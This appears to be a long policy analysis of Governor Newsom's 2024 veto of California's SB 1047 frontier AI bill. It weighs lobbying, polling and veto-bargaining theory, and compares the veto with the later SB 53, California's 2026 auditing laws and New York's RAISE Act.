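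Some of these endorsements may have carried little weight with Newsom. His relationship with Musk had soured after Musk threatened to move companies out of California and posted a doctored video of Kamala Harris, then the Democratic candidate for president. The actors' union cared a great deal about AI copies of performers, but Newsom addressed that concern separately. In the same month that he vetoed SB 1047, he signed bills giving performers more control over their digital likenesses.

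The two sides may also have had unequal access. Wiener told KQED that the governor's office did not engage with his office while the bill was in the legislature. He was not a neutral source, and his account does not cover September, when supporters did reach the governor's staff. Catie Stewart, a political consultant who used to work for Wiener, told White and Korte that opposition from billionaires such as Conway is "a scary thing" for a politician considering a presidential run. Actors and AI researchers could offer Newsom favourable publicity, but few of them had given as much to his earlier campaigns.

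### What the polls measured

Supporters argued that the public was on their side, and all but one of the main polls supported this claim. But groups with a position on regulation paid for these polls, and the questions differed greatly.

| Who paid for the poll | How the question described the bill | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation | Safety tests, and liability for catastrophic harm if developers had not taken appropriate precautions | Support of 54–64% in July, 60–70% in early August and 66–74% in late August |
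| Center for AI Safety, a sponsor of the bill (David Binder Research) | Tests and reasonable safeguards against harms such as biological weapons or a power-grid shutdown | 77% support |
| Economic Security Project, a sponsor of the bill (YouGov) | Almost the same wording | 78% support; 80% wanted Newsom to sign |
| California Chamber of Commerce, an opponent | A new state agency, fines of tens of millions of dollars for small startups, and a risk of losing jobs to other places | 28% support, 46% oppose, 26% neutral |

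The Institute gives its figures as ranges, apparently to allow for sampling error, and its question is the one from late August. YouGov surveyed registered voters across the United States, so its 78 per cent does not measure opinion in California.

The gap between 28 and 77 per cent is far too large to be sampling error. Respondents were mostly reacting to the description they heard. The Chamber's question was the more misleading of the two, because a small startup would rarely spend $100 million on training a model, and an August amendment removed the proposed new division from the bill. The sponsors' question was also one-sided. It mentioned biological weapons and reasonable safeguards but not costs, audits or any argument against the bill, and few people oppose reasonable safeguards against catastrophe when they aren't told what they would have to give up.

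The most useful poll used wording that people on both sides had agreed on, according to Astral Codex Ten. Californians supported the bill in that poll by 62 per cent to 25. This is good evidence that a majority liked the general idea, but not that they had thought about it much or would choose a candidate because of it.

That limits what we can infer from the polls about Newsom. If he had followed public opinion, he would have signed. He evidently gave more weight to something else, but he could reasonably have expected most voters to forget a veto on an unfamiliar subject. Transformer argued that voters would hold him personally responsible for a later AI catastrophe. That prospect would deter a politician only if he thought a catastrophe was likely and that people would connect it to his veto.

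### The reasons Newsom gave

In his veto message, Newsom wrote that SB 1047 could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. He also complained that the bill would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He wanted rules to depend on whether an AI system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He also thought the bill lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning evidence about how the technology was developing.

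Newsom's complaints that the bill was too narrow and that it was too broad are consistent if he thought cost was a bad measure of danger, so that the bill would catch harmless uses of large models and miss harmful small ones. His point about small models had some basis in the bill's text, since a dangerous model that cost $20 million to train would have escaped the main duties.

But the veto left small and large models equally uncovered. Astral Codex Ten doubted that anybody sincerely opposed the bill for regulating too few models, and noted that opponents had mostly feared it would regulate too many. If Newsom wanted the bill to cover smaller models, he could have asked Wiener to change it, and no report suggests that he did.

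Rules based on use can work well for a hospital or a bank that uses AI to make decisions, because a regulator can find the institution and penalise it. But SB 1047 was largely about people using a model to build a weapon or attack a power grid, and they would ignore a rule about permitted uses. Mowshowitz similarly argued that once a developer has built a system unsafely, the state cannot enforce limits on what users do with it. Newsom did not answer this point in his message.

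Newsom's wording resembles that of the bill's opponents in places. Lofgren said that her letters had called for a framework based on "empirical data", and Newsom wrote that California's rules must rest on "empirical evidence and science". NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) had objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse, which is close to his complaint about high-risk settings. But Lofgren wanted Congress to handle the issue, whereas Newsom thought that California might need to act alone. He also left out the opponents' objections about open-source software and startups. The similarities suggest that he had read or heard the opponents' arguments, but they do not show whether those arguments persuaded him or gave him a respectable way to explain a decision he had made on other grounds.

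### Five explanations for the veto

Observers offered several other explanations in 2024. Each would leave somewhat different traces.

| Explanation | Evidence that would set it apart | What is on record |
|---|---|---|
| Newsom believed his stated reasons | The same objections in his earlier remarks, or an offer of amendments | A general warning against overregulation in May; no reported offer |
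| He wanted to protect the state's economy | An estimate of lost jobs or tax revenue that he relied on | Many remarks about competitiveness; no reported estimate |
| He was thinking of national office | Testimony from advisers, or different decisions on bills that donors cared less about | Inference by outsiders; a mixed record on other technology bills |
| He was already cautious about such laws | A settled view before the campaign began | Earlier vetoes of similar kinds; his own claim to be undecided in September |
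| Lobbying changed his mind | A shift in his position after a particular contact | A great deal of contact; no reported shift |

The economic explanation fits Newsom's public remarks best. He told Benioff that "signing the wrong bills" over several years could badly damage California's competitiveness. The state's budget also depends heavily on income tax from wealthy residents, whose earnings rise and fall with the technology industry. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told White and Korte that Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill the industry opposed, and called him "actually quite risk-averse".

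SB 1047 may not have threatened the economy. It would have applied to any company that did business in California, so a developer could not have escaped it by moving its headquarters to Texas. Wiener called the prediction that companies would leave a "tired" argument, and told CalMatters that opponents had wrongly predicted the same thing about the state's privacy and net neutrality laws in 2018. But Newsom could have believed the warnings even if they were mistaken, and he had to decide before anyone could test them.

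The argument that Newsom vetoed the bill out of ambition is more speculative. He could not run for governor again, and a future presidential campaign would need wealthy donors. But it would also need voters, and the national YouGov poll suggested that they liked the bill. Harris was the Democratic candidate that autumn, so Newsom's own plans were presumably on hold, as KQED noted. Thad Kousser, a political scientist who studies Sacramento, told KQED that Newsom must be thinking about how people would judge him in five or ten years. That could as easily have been a reason to sign the bill as to veto it.

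The other bills Newsom signed make it harder to argue that he always did what technology companies wanted. In 2024 he approved 17 bills related to AI, on subjects such as deepfakes, data transparency and the labelling of AI content, according to Tony Samp of the law firm DLA Piper, quoted in Roll Call. He signed several of the deepfake bills on stage with Benioff. He also signed SB 976, which limits "addictive feeds" for children on social media. The Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, which both asked him to veto SB 1047, had opposed that bill too.

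This record rules out the simplest lobbying explanation, that industry groups always get their way. It is weaker evidence against a narrower one, that Newsom may have been willing to anger social media companies over children's safety, a popular and familiar cause, but unwilling to anger investors over the growth of a new industry. The 17 bills also fit the explanation that he objected to SB 1047 in particular, since most of those described in the press dealt with particular uses of AI, as he said good regulation should.

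There are also signs that Newsom leaned towards a veto before the campaign began. In 2023 he vetoed a bill that would have required a human operator in heavy autonomous trucks, and he vetoed a similar one the day before he vetoed SB 1047. He wrote that he had offered amendments to the second truck bill but its supporters had not accepted them. If Wiener's account is right, Newsom made less effort to find an acceptable version of SB 1047. A governor who objected only to the bill's design would have had more reason to negotiate, so Newsom may already have disliked the whole approach.

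After the veto, White and Korte called it one of Newsom's "least surprising moves of the year", but most outcomes look more predictable in hindsight. In late August, CalMatters had still found his intentions unclear.

The importance of lobbying depends largely on this starting point. Let *v* be the chance of a veto with all the lobbying that took place on both sides, and *u* the chance without any of it. If the lobbying as a whole could only have made a veto more likely, the chance that it decided the outcome, given that he did veto the bill, is

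(*v* − *u*) ÷ *v*.

Suppose, for illustration, that the lobbying raised the chance of a veto to 80 per cent. If the chance beforehand was about 16 per cent, Newsom's average veto rate, there is an 80 per cent chance that lobbying was decisive. If the chance beforehand was 40 per cent, the chance that lobbying was decisive is 50 per cent, and if it was 60 per cent, 25 per cent.

His average rate is surely too low a starting point for this bill, given his May remarks and the truck veto. A figure between 40 and 60 per cent seems more plausible, although nobody can measure it. On those assumptions, lobbying had a substantial chance of deciding the outcome, though probably no more than an even one. Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) went much further and called the veto "the result of a tech industry pressure campaign". White and Korte, the Los Angeles Times and KQED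 described the pressure in detail, but none reported a meeting or call after which Newsom changed his position.

Lobbying is also hard to separate from concern for the economy, because the lobbyists mainly argued that the bill would damage the economy. A company is lobbying a governor whether it gives him accurate information about compliance costs or reminds him of its donations. The first is an ordinary part of making laws, while the second would support the sponsors' complaint that money defeated the public's wishes. Letters and speeches contain many arguments about costs. Any pressure over donations would have been private, so its absence from the public record is weak evidence that it did not happen.

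Newsom's choice of advisers is another ambiguous sign. On the day of the veto, he announced a group to develop "common sense guardrails" and named Li among its leaders. She had interviewed him on stage earlier in the year, then publicly opposed the bill. Her AI company, World Labs, had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024), and Andreessen Horowitz was one of its investors. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, a sponsor of the bill, thought it "ironic" to give the task to outspoken opponents of the bill. Li replied that a group without people who build AI would be just as odd, and that large technology companies had long had the biggest say in such discussions. Newsom trusted her judgment, but that could have been because of her research.

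The governor's support for stronger rules in 2026 does not establish why he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, because the technology and the politics had changed in between.

### Is the veto a useful check?

Even if one official did stop SB 1047, there is a case that someone needed the power to do so. California's legislators so rarely vote no that the governor is arguably the first person prepared to reject many of their bills. He also sees all the year's bills together, so while a legislator can consider each AI bill separately, he has to ask how 18 of them would work in combination and what they would cost the whole state.

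Uncertainty strengthens this argument. Kousser told KQED that neither he nor many people in Sacramento could predict exactly how SB 1047 would affect the industry, so a veto may have seemed "the safer step". Newsom could sign an improved bill a year later, but a badly designed law might have been much harder to repair, since the legislature and the governor would have had to agree on every change.

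But the legislature rejects bills more often than the premise suggests, because it quietly kills many in committee. SB 1047 had also received more scrutiny than most bills and met unusually open dissent from Democrats, so it would have been an unlikely target for a veto meant to catch bills that nobody examined properly.

The veto may also encourage the careless voting it is supposed to correct, because members can more safely vote for a doubtful bill when a veto is likely. If Newsom vetoed fewer bills, some members might read them more carefully and vote against more of them.

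If SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of a catastrophe, waiting a year also meant a year without that protection, while companies trained more powerful models. Whether the veto was the safer step therefore depends on whether it would have been worse to have a costly law that did little or to lack a law that turned out to be necessary.

Lobbying is also easier to see in the legislature than in the governor's office. Legislative committees hold public hearings and record their votes, so anyone can see who objected and what changed as a result. A governor hears arguments on calls and in meetings that the public may never learn about, and a California governor has almost no reason to fear an override. He does have to explain a veto in writing, however. If Newsom's stated objections were his real ones, Wiener could learn from them what a second bill would have to address.

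## Did the veto stop regulation or change its terms?

Wiener introduced a second frontier AI bill, SB 53, on 7 January 2025, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The veto delayed regulation in California but did not prevent it. It also led to a much milder law, with no audits, no shutdown requirement and far smaller penalties.

### How a veto can change the next bill

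In *Explaining the Patterns*, Cameron (2000) uses a theory of sequential veto bargaining to explain why American presidents veto bills, why vetoed bills often return in a new form, and why Congress often concedes something in the later version. In this theory, legislators do not know how much the executive will accept, and they learn something about it from each veto.

The concessions depend on legislators' uncertainty about what the executive wants. Cameron and McCarty cite a proof by the political scientist David Primo that legislators who know exactly what the executive wants will make the same offer however many chances they have, so a veto would gain the executive nothing.

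In one of Cameron and McCarty's examples, with the numbers multiplied by ten, the status quo is at 0 and the legislature wants a law at 10. The executive prefers a law at either 6 or 2.5, and legislators don't know which. If he prefers 6, he would rather sign a bill at 10 than have no law, but if he prefers 2.5, he would accept nothing stricter than 5. If legislators can send him only one bill, they should send the one at 10 only if the probability that he prefers 2.5 is no more than 50 per cent.

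Now suppose they can try again after a veto, but with a 60 per cent chance that the effort collapses first, perhaps because another issue crowds it out. They can open at 10 and retreat to 5 if vetoed. This is worth doing as long as the chance of facing the tougher executive is no higher than 62.5 per cent, so a second chance makes them more willing to open at 10.

It can also tempt the milder executive to veto a bill he would rather have than no law. If he signs at 10, he ends up four points from the law he wants. If he vetoes and the bill at 5 follows, he is only one point away, but he is six points away if the effort collapses. With a 60 per cent chance of collapse, his expected distance after a veto is

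0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 6 = 4,

the same as if he signs. If the chance of collapse is any lower, and he expects the milder bill to follow, he does better by vetoing.

Newsom had good reason to expect another bill, since SB 1047's sponsors promised on the day of the veto to keep trying. He could have preferred SB 1047 to no law and still vetoed it in the hope of getting a milder bill. Nobody has reported that he reasoned this way, but the possibility makes his veto even weaker evidence of what he wanted.

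### The working group and the second bill

The expert group that Newsom announced with the veto, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, reported in June 2025. According to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, it called for transparency requirements and whistleblower protections and warned that competition between developers was undermining safety. Critics had complained that Newsom gave the task to opponents of SB 1047, including Fei-Fei Li, but the group still recommended legislation.

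By then, the Senate had already passed SB 53, on 28 May, and the Assembly approved it on 12 September with 59 ayes, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). A week before the Assembly vote, legislators had rewritten the bill as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (floor analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025)). The Senate accepted the changes 29–8 on 13 September, with three members absent (LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025)). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the final measure as adopting key elements of the working group's report.

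| Final votes | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Needed to override a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly ayes | 48 | 59 | 54 |
| Senate ayes | 30 | 29 | 27 |

Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 had enough votes in both chambers to override a veto. Diane Dixon, a Republican, and Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat, voted against SB 1047 on the Assembly floor but for SB 53. An election had changed the Assembly's membership in between, so switched votes like theirs explain only part of the increase in support.

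Anthropic was the first major developer to endorse SB 53. Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, called the new law "a positive step", KQED reported. But Giga Law's *California Law Requires AI Companies to Disclose Safety Protocols* describes the signing as the end of a lobbying battle with OpenAI and Meta, so Meta's praise is poor evidence that it had wanted the law. The California Chamber of Commerce, the trade group TechNet and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill. Economic Security California Action and Encode, which had both sponsored SB 1047, sponsored SB 53 along with the Secure AI Project.

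Wiener thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation". According to Wiener, the governor's office had not engaged with him in 2024 while SB 1047 was in the legislature.

### What the second bill kept

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, calls SB 1047 "a stricter version" of SB 53. The full text of SB 53, in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), shows how much stricter SB 1047 was.

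| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and some companies that fine-tune them | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; most duties only for those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm; no release if an unreasonable risk remained | None; large developers must follow their own framework |
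| Published safety framework | Required, with redactions | Required, with redactions |
| Incident reporting | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services; within 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Audits | Independent audit every year | None |
| Shutdown ability | Required for copies the developer controls | None |
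| Liability and penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%, mainly after harm or an imminent threat; damages and court orders | Up to $1 million per violation, without any need for harm; large developers only |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Public computing | Plans for CalCompute, if funded | Plans for CalCompute, if funded |

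The most serious losses are the duty of care and the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it assesses catastrophic risks and decides whether its safeguards are adequate, but it sets no minimum standard for adequacy. The words "due care" appear only in the legislature's opening findings, which impose no duty. A developer that finds its own framework too demanding can change it, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

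The penalties also shrank. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation that caused harm. SB 53 limits fines to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company large enough to face them. A developer that saved $50 million by skipping a precaution it had promised would probably worry more about its reputation than about the fine, unless a court found many separate violations. Frontier developers with less revenue must also report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the civil penalties don't apply to them.

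SB 53 kept incident reporting but narrowed it. SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights, but SB 53 requires this only if the theft leads to death or injury. It also raised the threshold for catastrophic property damage from $500 million to more than $1 billion.

SB 53 is stronger than SB 1047 in a few places. Before any harm occurred, SB 1047 would mostly have limited the attorney general to seeking a court order, whereas SB 53 allows a fine as soon as a large developer fails to publish its framework, breaks it or misleads the public about it. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, since a company may run a powerful system for months before releasing it. By the time they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators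 were involved. SB 53 also covers rich companies that SB 1047 would have missed because their training costs fall below $100 million.

SB 53 counts as a restraint by the standard set earlier, because developers must do things they could previously decline to do and the attorney general can penalise the largest ones. Legislators acknowledged in the statute that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. The main change for those companies is that they can no longer quietly stop publishing a framework or ignore the one they have.

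### Does the sequence fit the theory?

The California case broadly fits Cameron and McCarty's account. Newsom vetoed an ambitious bill, Wiener came back with a milder one, and Newsom signed it. Cameron and McCarty also predict that legislators will attempt an override more often when they pass a bill again, because they will have made concessions. SB 53 had the votes for an override, but California's legislature so rarely attempts one that this probably made no difference to Newsom. Wiener's second bill also counts against the rival explanation that Gilmour favours for many presidential vetoes, in which legislators pass a bill so that an outside audience can see it fail. If that had been Wiener's aim, he would have had less reason to write a version that Newsom could sign.

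The size of the concessions fits the theory less well. Cameron and McCarty expect legislators to concede less on important bills, whose powerful supporters can keep them on the agenda after a veto, but Wiener gave up the release ban, the audits and most of the financial risk to companies. The theory may fit California badly because its predictions come from disputes between presidents and Congress. Cameron found that important bills attracted more vetoes when different parties controlled the two branches, but not when one party controlled both, as in California. Newsom also took part in revising SB 53, so legislators did not have to infer what he wanted from the veto alone.

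More importantly, Wiener's concessions do not match Newsom's main complaint, that SB 1047 selected models by size and cost instead of by use. SB 53 dropped the cost threshold but kept the same limit of 10^26 operations, and it added a test based on the developer's revenue, which has even less to do with how people use a model. Small models remained outside the law, and legislators only noted that they might one day pose serious risks and need further legislation.

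Newsom's defenders can reasonably answer that a crude threshold does less damage when the duties attached to it are light, because a company with a harmless large model has to write reports rather than prove that the model is safe. Newsom had also asked for evidence about how the technology was developing, and SB 53 produces some. From 2027, the Department of Technology must review the law's definitions each year and recommend changes. It cannot make those changes itself, so any new definition needs another bill and the governor's signature. Under SB 1047, by contrast, an agency would have reset the computing threshold.

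Under this defence, the strictness of the duties matters more than which models they cover, but Newsom did not explain the veto that way. That is evidence against the bill-specific reading as he gave it, but not against a looser version in which he wanted some regulation and thought SB 1047 went too far.

Suppose SB 53 is at 4 on the earlier scale, which put the status quo at 1 and SB 1047 at 8. If Newsom signed SB 53 because he preferred it to no law, his own position is above 2.5. If he vetoed SB 1047 because he preferred no law to that bill, his position is below 4.5. A governor near 2.5 would have accepted nothing much stricter than SB 53. One near 4.5 would have accepted almost anything short of SB 1047, and in that case Wiener conceded far more than he needed to. The two decisions rule out a governor who wanted no new duties, but they don't show how strict a bill he would have signed.

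### Which companies got what they wanted?

SB 53 follows Anthropic's 2024 requests more closely than Newsom's veto message. In its letter of July 2024, the company had asked for five changes that SB 1047's final text refused outright. SB 53 grants four of them:

- Developers have 15 days to report most incidents instead of 72 hours.
- They no longer have to keep records that let outsiders repeat their tests.
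- Cloud companies no longer have to check large customers.
- The catch-all category of comparable harms is gone.

The fifth request was for narrower whistleblower protection. SB 53 partly grants it by protecting fewer people, although they can still report a catastrophic danger when no rule has been broken. The law also penalizes much the same conduct that Anthropic had suggested penalizing.

SB 53 is milder than Anthropic's own proposal in one respect. Anthropic had wanted developers to face liability if poor precautions contributed to a catastrophe. SB 53 creates no such liability, though it leaves existing law in place. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the company had worked with Wiener "to help bring industry to the table", but advocacy groups sponsored the bill and the working group had also recommended transparency, so the resemblance between the proposal and the bill does not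 prove that Anthropic dictated the text.

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and wrote that California would need to align its rules with any federal standards that were at least as protective (Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025)). He would hardly have invited other states to copy the law if he had wanted no regulation. But Clark also wanted to avoid a "patchwork" of state rules, and a mild law that other states copied would suit a developer better than several strict ones. SB 53 bars California's cities and counties from adding their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

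### The auditing laws of 2026

One amended version of SB 53 would also have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and send the results to the attorney general, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813* (2026). Legislators removed that requirement before the bill reached Newsom, although none of the objections in his 2024 veto message concerned audits. The committee identified several other AI bills that had since proposed audits, and in July 2026 it found that California had enacted no audit requirements for AI systems or models.

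Newsom signed two laws about AI auditing on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, the state will recognise "independent verification organizations" as qualified to assess AI systems. The Government Operations Agency will set rules for their expertise, methods and independence. AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public register of AI auditors. According to a review by the law firm WilmerHale on Mondaq, auditors must register before they offer or conduct the audits the law covers, and from 2029 they must meet standards of independence and keep their records for at least ten years.

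AB 1405 is compulsory for auditors, but neither it nor SB 813 requires frontier developers to hire one. The announcement from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls SB 813 a "voluntary flexible framework" and says that independent evaluation was one of the main recommendations of the governor's expert panel. If so, Newsom's experts supported outside scrutiny in 2025, the same year the legislature removed mandatory audits from SB 53. The state returned to the idea in 2026 but left it voluntary for frontier developers.

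An organisation called Fathom sponsored SB 813. The Omidyar Network and the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body, supported it. TechNet opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless it was amended. The Chamber doubted that the seven-member commission proposed in the July version could understand every field in which companies use AI. The signed law gives the work to the agency instead. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the September laws, according to *Newsom signs AI safety bills backed by Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), in which the news aggregator Byoviral Pulse relays a Politico report.

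One practical reason to start with the auditors is that a duty to hire them achieves little if unqualified ones can satisfy it. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the Chamber, TechNet and two other trade groups argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with no common standards and too few resources. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection accepted much of this, and concluded that the main obstacle to mandatory audits was the lack of a framework rather than a lack of interest. But companies that never want mandatory audits also have reason to say that the profession isn't ready. That objection will be much harder to make once the profession has standards and registered members.

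Newsom was willing to require audits elsewhere. In October 2025 he vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or other dangerous behaviour. The day after he signed the auditing laws, he signed SB 1119, which requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots and lets families sue over harm to children. Unlike the veto of SB 1047, this veto was followed by a law with both audits and serious liability. That fits Newsom's stated preference for rules based on particular uses, though protecting children is also much more popular than supervising the training of large models.

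### A willing state, or willing developers?

On the more favourable interpretation, California proved willing to regulate. Newsom signed SB 53, a frontier AI law, within a year of the veto. It won more Assembly votes than SB 1047 and passed over the objections of the state's main business lobby. If the technology industry as a whole could block legislation, SB 53 would have failed.

The less favourable interpretation is that the state regulated only on terms that large developers accepted. The best evidence against this would be a costly duty that California enacted even though all of them opposed it. We know of no such duty in SB 53, since Anthropic endorsed the whole bill and legislators had dropped most of SB 1047's expensive requirements. But if OpenAI and Meta fought the bill and lost, the state did not need every large developer's consent. It is more accurate to say that California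 passed a law once at least one leading developer supported its terms.

A mild law can also make a stricter one harder to pass. On the earlier scale, a governor at 4.4 would have accepted any bill up to 7.8 when the status quo was at 1. Once SB 53 has moved the status quo to 4, he will accept nothing beyond 4.8, because he already has nearly everything he wants. The voluntary audits of 2026 are the kind of small step we would then expect. A larger step would need a governor with different views or events that changed this one's mind, and the reports that SB 53 requires could help change it.

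By the summer of 2026, leading developers' objections no longer fully explained the limits of California's law. In a June essay quoted by the Assembly committee, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing of the most capable models and for powers to block the release of any that failed. His proposal was close to the release ban Newsom had vetoed in 2024 and went well beyond anything he signed in September.

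## Have other governors and the president played the same part?

At least two other governors have received frontier AI bills since Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Kathy Hochul of New York signed one in December 2025 after insisting on a much weaker text. JB Pritzker of Illinois signed one in July 2026 that includes an audit requirement California had dropped. The U.S. Senate voted almost unanimously to let states keep regulating AI, and President Trump then ordered federal agencies to fight the state laws he considered onerous.

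These cases help test the three readings of Newsom's veto, because only one of them, that governments in general will not restrain AI developers, predicts similar refusals no matter who holds office.

### New York's RAISE Act

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 resembled SB 1047. It covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, about the same as SB 1047's maximums for a model just over that bill's cost threshold.

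Hochul, a Democrat, had until the end of the year to sign or veto the RAISE Act. Under New York law, the bill would have died if she had done neither, which is called a pocket veto. In California, SB 1047 would have become law unless Newsom vetoed it.

She used nearly all of that time. Technology lobbyists argued that state laws should be uniform so that companies would know what to expect, and negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). In November a political fundraising network backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also put pressure on Bores, one of the bill's sponsors, by announcing plans to campaign against him.

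City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that Hochul opened the talks with a complete rewrite of the bill that copied SB 53 almost word for word, and treated it as her best offer. Legislators refused to weaken the bill that much, and the talks stalled for a while. The final deal used California's text as its base and added some stricter terms.

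| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | SB 53, the basis of Hochul's offer | Deal of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Companies that spent over $100 million on computing power | Companies with annual revenue above $500 million | Same as SB 53 |
| Unreasonably dangerous models | No release | No ban | No ban |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
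| Highest fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Under the deal, companies must also report an incident if they reasonably believe one has happened, and must describe their safety measures in detail. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Gounardes told City & State that this was "the strongest law in the country". An article in San Francisco Public Press called the New York and California laws nearly indistinguishable in effect and said the industry had shaped both.

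Gounardes's claim was fair at the time, since California had no such office and gave companies far longer to report. But the stricter terms mostly concern how quickly and fully companies must report to the state. Legislators gave up the release ban, which could have stopped a company from selling a product. They also gave up the spending test, so a new company that raises billions from investors but earns little will escape the main duties.

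Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, on the understanding that legislators would pass the agreed changes in the new year through a follow-up bill, known in New York as a chapter amendment. If they had not passed them, the stricter June text would have remained law. Legislators had good reason to keep the agreement, because Hochul would also decide whether to sign their later bills. The sponsors introduced the amendments in January 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

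This practice gives a New York governor more power than she would have in the simple model of vetoes. In the earlier example, the status quo was at 1 on a scale of strictness, the median legislator at 7 and the governor at 4. If legislators make the final offer, they can get a law at 7, because the governor dislikes it no more than having no law. If the governor makes the final offer, she can propose her own position, 4, and legislators will accept it because 1 is even further from theirs. Hochul did not quite make the final offer, since she had to improve on her "best offer", but she evidently got most of what she asked for.

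New York and California ended up with similar frontier AI laws, even though Hochul signed New York's bill and Newsom vetoed California's first one. Both governors received a bill with a release ban and large fines, and both later signed a law without them. This took 13 months in California, from the first bill's passage to the signing of the second, and six months in New York, where there was no veto.

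The link between lobbying and the outcome is easier to see in New York, where lobbyists asked for California's terms and Hochul proposed them. She may also have thought it sensible to copy a law that another large state had just adopted.

### Hochul's later decisions

On 20 November 2026 Hochul vetoed a bill that would have required generative AI platforms to display a notice that their output may be inaccurate. The legislature had passed it almost unanimously, according to Campbell (2026), *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*. Its sponsors, Clyde Vanel and Kristen Gonzalez, introduced it after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including them.

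Hochul wrote that the bill took an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" and might violate free-speech protections because it would have covered artistic work that nobody expects to be factual. Trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and other technology companies had lobbied against the bill on constitutional grounds. Netflix and the Motion Picture Association also lobbied her on it.

Her reasons resemble Newsom's. In 2024 he objected that SB 1047 applied strict standards regardless of how people used a model. On 30 September 2026 he vetoed SB 903, which would have banned companies from offering psychotherapy through chatbots. He called the bill too broad and invited a narrower version (National Law Review, 2026). A governor can call almost any general rule too broad, and so reject a popular bill without rejecting its purpose.

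The accuracy bill would also have cost companies very little. ChatGPT already displays such a warning, and the others would have had to add only a line of text, so fear of driving AI companies out of the state is a poor explanation for this veto. Hochul may have sincerely worried about free speech, but an exemption for creative work might have addressed much of that concern, and she knew how to bargain for changes, as she did with the RAISE Act.

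A nearly unanimous legislature has more than the two-thirds it needs to override a New York governor's veto. But Vanel told Campbell he hoped to find a compromise with Hochul the following year.

Hochul was more willing to act against data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models. On the last official day of its session in June 2026, New York's legislature passed a one-year pause on building large ones. Her office told Hallum (2026), in *New York State Lawmakers Pass One-Year Data Center Construction Moratorium*, only that she would review the bill. A week later, she said in Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *Hochul* (2026) that she had over 850 bills to consider by the end of December.

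In July she issued an executive order imposing her own pause, of up to a year, on projects that use more than 50 megawatts of power. Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *Push still on for more extensive data center legislation* (2026) reported that her order had wider exemptions than the legislature's bill and left out its permanent rules, such as special electricity rates and a requirement for 90 per cent renewable energy by 2040. Bill Conrad, an Assembly member who voted for the bill, asked why she wouldn't "just sign our bill" and expected her to seek amendments. She had not decided on the bill by 23 November.

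The order shows that a governor can restrain part of the AI industry without waiting for legislators. It was also politically useful to Hochul, who made the pause a key part of her re-election campaign when polls showed deep public scepticism about data centres. Technology companies strongly oppose the legislature's version, so signing it would be better evidence that she is willing to defy them. But data centres raise electricity bills and change neighbourhoods, and a governor who acts on complaints about these effects may still not want to regulate AI models.

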